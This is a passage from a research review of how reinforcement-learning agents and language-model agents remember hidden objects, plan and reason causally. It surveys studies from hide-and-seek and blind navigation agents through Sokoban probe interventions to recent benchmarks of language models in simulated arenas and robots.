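The permanence result is the most relevant here and has the smallest reported lead, 4.4 percentage points. Some of that lead may come from better vision. In separate tests on single images, where memory cannot help, the cache agent's visual features also outperformed those of a navigation agent, an object classifier and a network trained to reconstruct images.

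Weihs and colleagues also tested whether the seeker acts on what it remembers. They forced it to turn away from an object it had seen, then measured which way it turned next. Seeing the object raised the log-odds of turning back by 0.08 compared with a control. If the seeker would otherwise have turned either way equally often, this would raise its chance of turning back from 50% to 52%. The effect is statistically reliable but small, which suggests that what the seeker remembers has very little influence on its behaviour.

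In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Each agent received no information about objects outside its line of sight. The hiders had the first 96 of 240 steps to prepare while the seekers could not move. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers later learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the arena before building.

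Hiders are rewarded in game after game for locking a ramp and walking away, so they could learn to do this without expecting the ramp to stay where it is, even though they seem to expect it. Baker and colleagues therefore gave the trained agents separate tests of abilities such as object counting, navigation and construction. They listed object permanence among the abilities they hoped to measure.

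The researchers trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each test and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents previously rewarded for exploring. On several tests, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster or reached a higher score, but the researchers describe the differences as "not drastic". They suggest that the skills learned in the game were too entangled to adapt easily. These results show that something useful carried over from the game, but not what it was.

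Training may also have given the hide-and-seek agents little reason to develop a long memory, because the learning signal went back only 10 steps.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Stronger evidence of long memory comes from agents that cannot see. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained LSTM agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents sensed only their own movement. They were rewarded for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, and nothing in the network's design favoured maps.

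In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, where 100% means always taking the shortest route and a failed attempt counts as zero. A hand-coded wall-following rule that used an oracle to choose between left and right scored 46%.

To test whether the agents used their memory, the researchers rebuilt the memory state from only the most recent steps. With a single step, the agents almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. This shows that the agents use information from far back, but not what that information is. A memory transplant gave a better idea:

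1. An agent walked from a starting point to a target.
2. The researchers copied its final memory state into a second agent of the same design, placed at the same starting point.
3. The second agent, which had been through training with such transplants, made the same trip.

The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, but about 13 points lower when it received an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network moved along the same route. The transplanted memory therefore accounts for about 13 of the 22 points by which the second agent beat the first. The memory helped just as much on the trip from target back to start. The second agent also cut out detours and took shortcuts through places the first had never been, so the memory contained more than a list of movements.

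But the second agent had learned to use such memories through its own training. The experiment therefore shows that the first agent's memory contains information in a form that a navigator can use, but it doesn't show that the first agent uses this information to plan shortcuts.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory state. The predicted and real plans overlapped by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when using an untrained agent's memory. Positions visited on a detour were harder to recover than others, which fits the earlier finding that a network trained by reward loses information irrelevant to reward.

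Two further results limit how far this extends to other agents. An agent trained in a single house learned the shortest paths there but never reached the goal in a new one, so good navigation alone doesn't show that an agent can map new places. The researchers also found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera. They suspect that maps develop only when a task has no easier solution. If so, agents in Animal-AI have less need to develop them, because they can see.

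A map can record locations relative to a fixed point or relative to the agent. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), a probe could read a foraging agent's position relative to a fixed origin, and did so better as training progressed, but it did no better than chance at reading distances relative to the agent.

### Changing a plan inside a Sokoban agent

The clearest evidence that an agent uses the information a probe finds in its internal states comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid and can easily get a box permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent without a world model. The agent has three recurrent layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move.

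The researchers asked whether the agent forms plans, meaning sequences of future actions that it evaluates and then follows. They proceeded as follows:

1. **Choose facts that a plan would contain.** For each square, they recorded the direction from which the agent would next enter it, or "never". They did the same for the direction in which a box would next leave it.
2. **Probe for those facts.** A linear probe predicted each answer from the 32 numbers for that square. It did far better than a probe trained on the visible board. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares helped little, so the network stores each fact at the square it concerns.
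3. **Watch the plan develop.** When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the probe's predictions of its later moves improved with each extra round of computation. In some levels, the agent first planned a blocked route and then replaced it.
4. **Change the plan.** To make the network represent answer k at a square, they added the probe's own vector for that answer to the square's numbers g:

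$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers used 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for one direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level using the long route. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with random vectors of similar size as a control.

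| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe's vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one set to another. The gap is still large in most cases, and smallest for the box's route in layer 1. Adding "never" may simply have acted like a wall across the short route. But the researchers specified only the beginning of the long route, and in the examples they show, the network filled in the remaining squares itself, as one would expect if it uses these numbers to plan.

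There is also some evidence that the agent's planning transfers to new kinds of level. It formed sensible plans in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared, neither of which it had seen in training.

The agent sees the whole board in Sokoban, so the study concerns planning rather than memory of hidden objects. The same method would suit the three-wall task. After the reward has dropped out of sight, researchers could add the vector for a different wall and see which ramp the agent climbs.

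### Comparing memory with the exact belief state

In small tasks, researchers can calculate the exact belief state and compare it with an agent's memory. Lambrechts and colleagues measured how much information the two shared. In their 50-cell maze, networks with more shared information also earned more reward (a correlation of 0.82). But this measure does not show whether a memory state is organised like a belief.

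Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, used a stricter test. One of their tasks is the Tiger problem, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the treasure door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives a report of the tiger's location that is correct 80% of the time. After one report of "left", the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.80. After "left, right, left" it is also 0.80, because one "left" and the "right" cancel out.

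An exact belief state is the same for these two histories, but a network may store them differently. A decoder could still calculate the right belief from either memory state, so decoding alone cannot show whether the network stores them differently. Kuo and colleagues could decode beliefs well even from an untrained recurrent network, because random weights give most histories a distinct state and their decoder was powerful enough to compute the beliefs from those states.

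They therefore trained one network to convert memory states into beliefs and another to convert beliefs into memory states. The second conversion fails if histories that lead to the same belief lead to different memory states. They also fed the converted states to the policy that normally uses the real ones and measured how much the reward changed.

The study compared two kinds of agent with almost the same design, a recurrent network followed by a small layer of 4 to 16 numbers. The first kind learned everything from reward. The second trained its memory only by predicting the next observation and reward, and used reward to train only its policy. The table gives the mean squared error of each conversion for the small layer, multiplied by 100.

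| Task | Memory to belief, reward only | Memory to belief, prediction | Belief to memory, reward only | Belief to memory, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two slot machines | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Tiger that sometimes moves | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Cart with a hidden goal | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

In the Tiger row, the agent trained only by reward would look better if judged by decoding alone. The reverse conversion shows that its memory also contained much information that is not in the belief. The reverse errors depend on the size of each network's internal numbers, so part of the gap may reflect scale rather than content unless the researchers put those numbers on a common scale.

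Both agents earned close to the maximum reward in all of these tasks except the oracle bandit, so their scores on the other tasks would not have revealed the difference. In the oracle bandit, one of ten levers gives 5 points and the others give 1. An eleventh lever gives very little, but the amount identifies the best lever. The reward-trained agent learned to pull the eleventh lever first but did not use this information consistently, whereas the agent trained by prediction learned the best strategy.

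Kuo and colleagues also tested transfer by training agents on the moving tiger task with reports that were correct 70% of the time, then testing them with reports that were correct 80% of the time. The agent trained by prediction scored −15.9, close to the best possible, while the other agent scored −25.6. This fits the idea that a memory organised like a belief adapts better to new conditions, though training by prediction might also help in other ways.

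An agent's memory state can differ from the full belief without being faulty. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) argues that it needs to hold only what the best action depends on, which is how expected future reward would change if the hidden state were slightly different. An agent that can tell which way to move to increase that reward can act well without representing every possibility, and the missing information may matter only when the task changes.

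### How much associative learning can explain

Lind and Vinken argued in 2021 that associative learning with a short memory trace is enough for many of the tests given to animals. In associative learning, an action becomes more likely in response to a stimulus if reward has followed it before. One common version of the rule is

$$v(s,a) \leftarrow v(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + w(s') - v(s,a)\big]$$

Here v(s, a) is the strength of the link between stimulus s and action a, r is the reward, α is the learning rate, and w(s') is the learned value of the next stimulus. Because stimuli that precede a reward become valuable themselves, the rule can build up long sequences of actions. A memory trace is a fading after-effect of a stimulus, which can take the place of s once the stimulus is gone.

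This rule closely resembles reinforcement learning, so the account is compatible with how these agents learned. But it challenges the description of what they learned, because an agent that appears to know where an object is may have only a trace and a habit.

The account explains several of the results well. A trace of where food disappeared, linked to walking there, is enough to solve the three-wall task and to produce the cache seeker's slight tendency to turn back, if it lasts long enough. Judging free space requires a trace of only one earlier view. The hide-and-seek agents played millions of games, so they could have learned their strategies as long sequences of rewarded actions.

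A fading trace and an exact belief are sometimes almost the same. If the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step, the exact belief that it is on the left after two reports of "left" is 0.92. A trace that keeps 80% of its strength (measured in log-odds) at each step and adds each new report also gives 0.92. An agent could therefore behave almost perfectly in this task with only a trace.

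Other results are harder to explain this way. In Lampinen and colleagues' box task, the agent must remember three pairings of object and box, so a single trace is not enough. The blind navigators used information from hundreds of steps earlier, and their memory supported return trips and shortcuts that the first agent had never taken. In Sokoban, changing a few squares led the network to represent a whole new route. A link between the present board and the next action would not contain that route.

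*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* suggests a direct test of the account. It compares full sequences with altered ones that preserve only short-range patterns. If a network stores only a short trace, the exact belief should be equally readable from both. The paper reports that the language models held more information about the belief than neighbouring symbols could supply. Researchers could run the same comparison on an agent's memory state.

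For hidden objects, the blackout versions of the chick task can play this role, because a trace of the reward's last visible position would lead the agent to the wrong place. A trace of the reward's direction could lead it to the correct wall, but only if training had already linked that direction with searching on that side.

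## Agents that start from pretrained language and vision models

An associative learner starts without any link between hidden food and searching, so it has to learn that link from rewards. A pretrained language model has already learned from text that a ball is still there after it rolls behind a sofa. In pretraining, a network learns to predict parts of a large collection of text, images or video. Developers then usually train the model further, partly by reinforcement. It can act as an agent once a program converts its written output into movements.

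In the T-maze, an agent that learns only from reward has to learn both to store the cue and to act on it, and neither skill helps without the other. A pretrained language model can receive the cue as words, which stay in its context (the text and images it can use when choosing its next action), and it can already follow written directions. In the earlier two-number model, storage and use would both start close to 1, so the agent would have little left to learn from reward.

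Remembering past observations is much easier for these agents, as long as the observations fit in the model's context. Updating them is still a problem, because "turn left" stays in the context after a newer sign reads "turn right", and the model has to work out which applies. For object permanence, pretraining provides the expectation that hidden things persist, but the agent must still notice where a hidden object such as food went and get there. For causal reasoning, pretraining provides knowledge of familiar causes and some strategies for experimenting, but not the rule of an unfamiliar machine. Many language models still struggle with conjunctive blicket detectors, which activate only when the right combination of objects is placed on them.

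### Language models in the Animal-AI arena

*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* tested three models from 2024 in the arena: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None had been trained there. They attempted the same 40 tasks as the children in the 2022 study, with three tries per task.

At each turn, the model received an image and its remaining health, then wrote a short script. "Go" moved the agent, "Turn" rotated it, and "Think" let the model reason in words without moving. All earlier images and scripts from the episode stayed in the context, so the model did not need to learn what to store.

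The models passed some tasks on levels 1 and 2 and occasionally one on levels 5, 6 and 8. They did not outperform the ten best competition agents on any level, and their results were close on levels 3, 8, 9 and 10 only because both groups passed few tasks. The children did clearly better overall. The models came within the children's usual range only on levels 4, 5, 9 and 10, where the models' scores were very low.

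The researchers also added an example playthrough to the instructions, to match the video the children had watched. The playthrough made no consistent difference on the first three levels. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, while Gemini did worse on both.

These scores are weak evidence about object permanence, because the models did poorly even when the food was in view. The controls probably explain much of this:

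- A new image arrived only after a script had finished. If food rolled behind a wall during a long movement, the model could miss it entirely.
- Each episode allowed at most 30 scripts, and the instructions told models not to turn and move in the same one. That left 15 pairs of a turn and a move.
- The instructions also ruled out turns of less than 25 degrees, so a small correction took two turns in opposite directions. The models often lined up almost correctly and then just missed the food.

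The models also had some help from their instructions, which warned that food might be behind them and that the lights might go out, and told them to use what they had learned about the arena if that happened. An agent trained by reward has to discover all of this. But advice about searching is of little use to an agent that can't reliably reach what it sees. Voudouris and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on dogs. Early experiments obscured the dogs' abilities, while later ones using several independent measures suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

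### Newer models on tests made for rodents

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Animal-AI experiment with newer models. The nearest substitute is *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026), which converts nine classic rodent experiments into small text-character maps. The instructions include how to move but not the goal, which the model has to work out from the rewards.

One of the nine, the radial arm maze, tests working memory. Four of its eight arms contain food, and the agent must collect all four pieces without re-entering any arm. By default, the model sees its last five observations and actions. It can also write and keep up to 500 characters of notes.

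| Player | Radial arm maze | Average over nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, best open-weight model | 10% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 86.7% |
| Rodents, approximate | 70% | 78.9% |

All the models used the same interface, so the improvement must come from the models. The exact figures are less certain. Each proprietary model except GPT-4.1 had only ten tries per task in each of three map styles, and its score comes from the best style. Ten successes in ten tries are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. The rodent figures are estimates from published learning curves, and the animals had several sessions of training.

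The experiment also shows that a model may not use past observations well even when it can see them. Bugaud varied how many past steps the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could see. It succeeded in 57.0% of trials with one step, but only 26.7% with ten. Each task had only 15 trials, but the success rate fell each time more steps were added. The model may have had trouble separating useful observations from outdated ones. If so, its own short notes were more useful than a longer history.

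Pretrained models can also do worse than a simple learner. In the shuttle box task, the agent must learn to move to the other compartment between a signal and the punishment that follows it. A basic reinforcement learning program that stores a value for each situation and action succeeded every time, while most of the proprietary models succeeded 10% to 40% of the time. The task needs hardly any memory, but the agent must change its behaviour quickly in response to reward.

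### Seeing, choosing where to look, and moving

An agent can fail to find a hidden object because it forgot the object, misread an image, looked in the wrong place or moved badly. *ESI-BENCH* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates errors in seeing from errors in choosing where to look, using 3,081 questions about simulated rooms. In one example, the agent has to say whether a glass contains a chestnut. It can walk around, look from above, or pick up the glass and pour it out, taking up to 30 steps before it must answer.

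The agent chooses from a list of high-level actions, so the test does not require precise movement. The researchers also gave each model the images from an ideal sequence of actions, so that it only had to interpret them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when players chose their own views and when they received the ideal ones.

| Question type | GPT-5, own | GPT-5, ideal | Gemini 3.1, own | Gemini 3.1, ideal | People, own | People, ideal |
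|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid containment | 42.5 | 95.0 | 67.5 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 100 |
| Partial occlusion | 47.4 | 86.3 | 70.5 | 88.4 | 80.0 | 87.4 |
| Unobserved change | 51.4 | 77.0 | 47.3 | 74.5 | 70.8 | 81.0 |
| Counting with occlusion | 13.3 | 56.7 | 10.0 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 76.7 |

With ideal views, both models came close to people on the first three types of question. When they had to find the evidence themselves, GPT-5's score on containment fell by more than half, while people's hardly changed. GPT-5 did no better on containment by exploring than with 30 images from a random route. V-MPO had the opposite problem in Alchemy, where it collected enough evidence but failed to work out the rule.

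Hong and colleagues found that the models answered too early and with high confidence, often after moving in one direction to views that could only confirm their first guess. People instead looked for views that could prove their guess wrong. Even from the ideal viewpoint, GPT-5 judged the geometric arrangement of objects correctly only 26% of the time, so choosing views is not the only weakness.

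The models in this comparison are no longer the strongest. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedExploreGym*, tested newer models on 307 tasks in simulated streets, homes and workplaces. The agent must explore, talk to characters and act on what they say, sometimes after the instructions have changed. Software tools plan and carry out the walking, so clumsy movement can't explain the agent's failures.

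| Model | Memory tasks | Parts of memory tasks | Instruction tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 63.5% | 75.5% | 79.6% | 67.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.6% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 63.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.2% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 60.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.4% | 71.5% | 79.6% | 62.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 28.9% | 64.2% | 72.2% | 52.8% |

The first four models had identical scores on tasks about understanding and adapting to instructions, but their scores on memory and state tracking ranged from 40.4% to 63.5%. Models that are otherwise similar therefore still differ in memory. The percentages imply 52 memory tasks, so the best and worst of these four are 12 tasks apart.

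Ji and colleagues also note that agents complete parts of a task more often than the whole task, and they attribute this gap to difficulty in maintaining information and coordinating decisions. The gap would appear even without that difficulty, because an agent that completes each of five independent parts 90% of the time will finish the whole task only 59% of the time. The absolute scores are also hard to interpret because the researchers removed tasks that were too easy.

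Movement is the main obstacle for the language models in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). They control a simulated robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice episodes, then ten scored episodes in new rooms. It carries over only the notes and code it wrote during practice.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model completed every walking episode. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

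These failures are weak evidence about memory or hidden objects, because none of the ten tasks was designed to test either. The practice phase is more relevant, because these models can write down a suspected cause of a failure and read it before the next attempt, whereas a reward-trained agent has to adjust its weights over many episodes to find out which movement caused the failure. How much this helps depends on whether the model identifies the right cause.

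Results like these depend heavily on the interface. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. The 2024 Animal-AI scores may also have depended as much on the scripts as on the models.

### Memory in robots that use pretrained models

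Robots controlled by general-purpose language models have improved quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now rank first and second in the company's index, ahead of systems built specifically for robots.

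Few of these tests isolate memory. The best evidence comes from an experiment that removed it, described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report on the RoboColiseum simulation. A robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra put blocks into a box in all four layouts tested when it had its full history, but in only two without it. In both failures, it had already picked up the block, then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it.

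Since the robot could still see and grasp the block, it probably failed because it had lost the record of what it had just tried. Four layouts are far too few to measure the size of the effect. The robot also used its history to avoid repeating a mistake, which is different from remembering where something is hidden.

A test on real robots comes closer to searching for a hidden object. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), another Chinese news report, covers Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, each repeated 30 times. They include finding a covered marker pen and following a hidden instruction on a red sticky note. The average success rate across all tasks rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. This average includes tasks such as tying a knot and unfolding a T-shirt, so it does not show how much the search for the pen improved. A robot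 can also find the pen by lifting everything in sight, without having seen anyone hide it.

Zhang and colleagues' Cover Blocks experiment therefore still separates memory from handling most clearly, because it varied only the robot's access to the past. No comparable experiment seems to exist for the latest language models.

### Reinforcement learning on causal questions

Most of the agents above had no further training on the tasks they attempted, so their results do not show what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this on causal questions. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones.

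Each problem describes ten variables, each with two possible values, the arrows between them and all the relevant probabilities. The three kinds of question match the earlier ones about the lamp: association (somebody sees it lit), intervention (somebody lights it by hand) and counterfactual (what if somebody had unscrewed the bulb?).

The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability for each value. The answer counts as correct only if the probabilities are within 0.01 of the true ones. The problem supplies the whole causal diagram, so the model only has to choose the right calculation and carry it out.

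This makes intervention easier than association, the reverse of the usual order. The model can use the timer's stated probability unchanged when someone lights the lamp by hand, but when the lamp is only observed to be lit, it first has to calculate how likely the timer is to be running.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 8,000 questions of one kind, then tested them on all three kinds with new causal models. For comparison, they trained other copies to give the correct answer without any reasoning.

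| Test | Where reinforcement learning did better | Where direct training did better |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question as in training | Association and intervention, 7 and 32 billion | All questions at 3 billion, counterfactuals at every size |
| Different kind of question | 7 and 32 billion | No advantage at 7 or 32 billion |

In the two larger models, reinforcement learning reduced basic errors such as ignoring a dependency or treating an intervention as an observation. The models also learned to add up the possibilities a few variables at a time instead of writing one very large sum. Another AI model identified these changes in the written reasoning, and the researchers agreed with 25 of the 30 error judgements they checked in a small sample.

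The smallest model learned the wrong lesson. Before training, it attempted the calculation but rarely got it right. Afterwards, it mostly skipped the calculation and guessed. A likely reason is that this kind of training can only strengthen reasoning that sometimes succeeds. For each question, the model makes 32 attempts, and training makes the better ones more probable. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

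$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

A group of attempts has a 97% chance of containing at least one correct calculation when p is 10%, but only a 3% chance when p is 0.1%, which leaves training with almost nothing to reinforce. The T-maze poses a similar problem, because an agent that never uses the cue gets no reward for storing it. Pretraining helps by raising p. Without further training, a 32-billion-parameter model that wrote out its reasoning beat the directly trained model of the same size on association and intervention.

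Counterfactual questions show the limit of reinforcement training. The standard method for answering them makes two copies of the diagram, one for what happened and one for the imagined change, with shared hidden causes. The researchers found no attempt at this in the samples of reasoning they read from before and after training, and explaining the method in the instructions hardly helped. Reinforcement improved steps the models could already sometimes carry out, but it did not teach them a method they never tried. The models are small by current standards, so a stronger one might start with enough skill for the same training to work.

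### Scale and variety without language

If the earlier agents failed mainly because they trained too little and on too few tasks, an agent without language should succeed with enough training on enough tasks. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team (2023) tested this in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Their agent, AdA, learned from reward in a very wide range of generated 3D tasks. Many of these tasks had hidden rules about what happens when certain objects touch, so the agent had to experiment to discover them.

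AdA used meta-reinforcement learning, a large transformer as its memory, and a curriculum that favoured tasks at the edge of its ability. On new tasks it experimented, remembered the results between attempts, and adapted about as fast as people, without changing its weights. It adapted better with a larger network, a longer memory and a wider range of training tasks.

This is strong evidence that agents can learn both to remember and to experiment from reward, without knowledge from text. It also fits the success of Dasgupta and colleagues' agents on new causal graphs, since those agents also had very varied training. But V-MPO had both scale and variety in Alchemy and still barely improved on random dipping. AdA's curriculum may explain part of the difference, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

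AdA's new tasks also came from the same simulated world as its training tasks, and the study did not isolate object permanence by pairing tasks with hidden objects with similar tasks where the objects were visible. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent on tens of millions of generated 2D physics tasks, and the agent could solve some new hand-designed ones without further training. This study did not isolate object permanence either, because the agent can see the whole scene and does not need to remember hidden objects.

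One interpretation of all these results is that agents struggled because they were trained from scratch at small scale. The AdA results support this directly, as does the box task, in which Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned from practice to find objects hidden a minute earlier. On this interpretation, Dreamer-v3 failed the hidden-food tests because it had too few chances to learn that searching leads to reward.

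The other reading is that knowledge from language hides a weakness in acting on objects that are out of sight. A model may know that a covered object still exists and recognise it from the right angle, yet fail to move to that angle. The best evidence for this is GPT-5's fall from 95.0% to 42.5% on containment. But in most of those questions the agent did not see anyone hide the object, so the failure is more in gathering evidence than in remembering a hiding place.

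The radial arm maze results complicate both readings. The open-weight models had also learned from huge amounts of text, and increasing their size from 7 to 72 billion parameters did not help, so general knowledge was not enough to keep track of the visited arms. Bugaud suspects that the newer proprietary models succeeded because of their later training, including reinforcement learning with tools, but their developers have not published enough about that training to test this. If Bugaud is right, part of the apparent advantage of language came from reinforcement learning at a much larger scale than any Animal-AI agent received.
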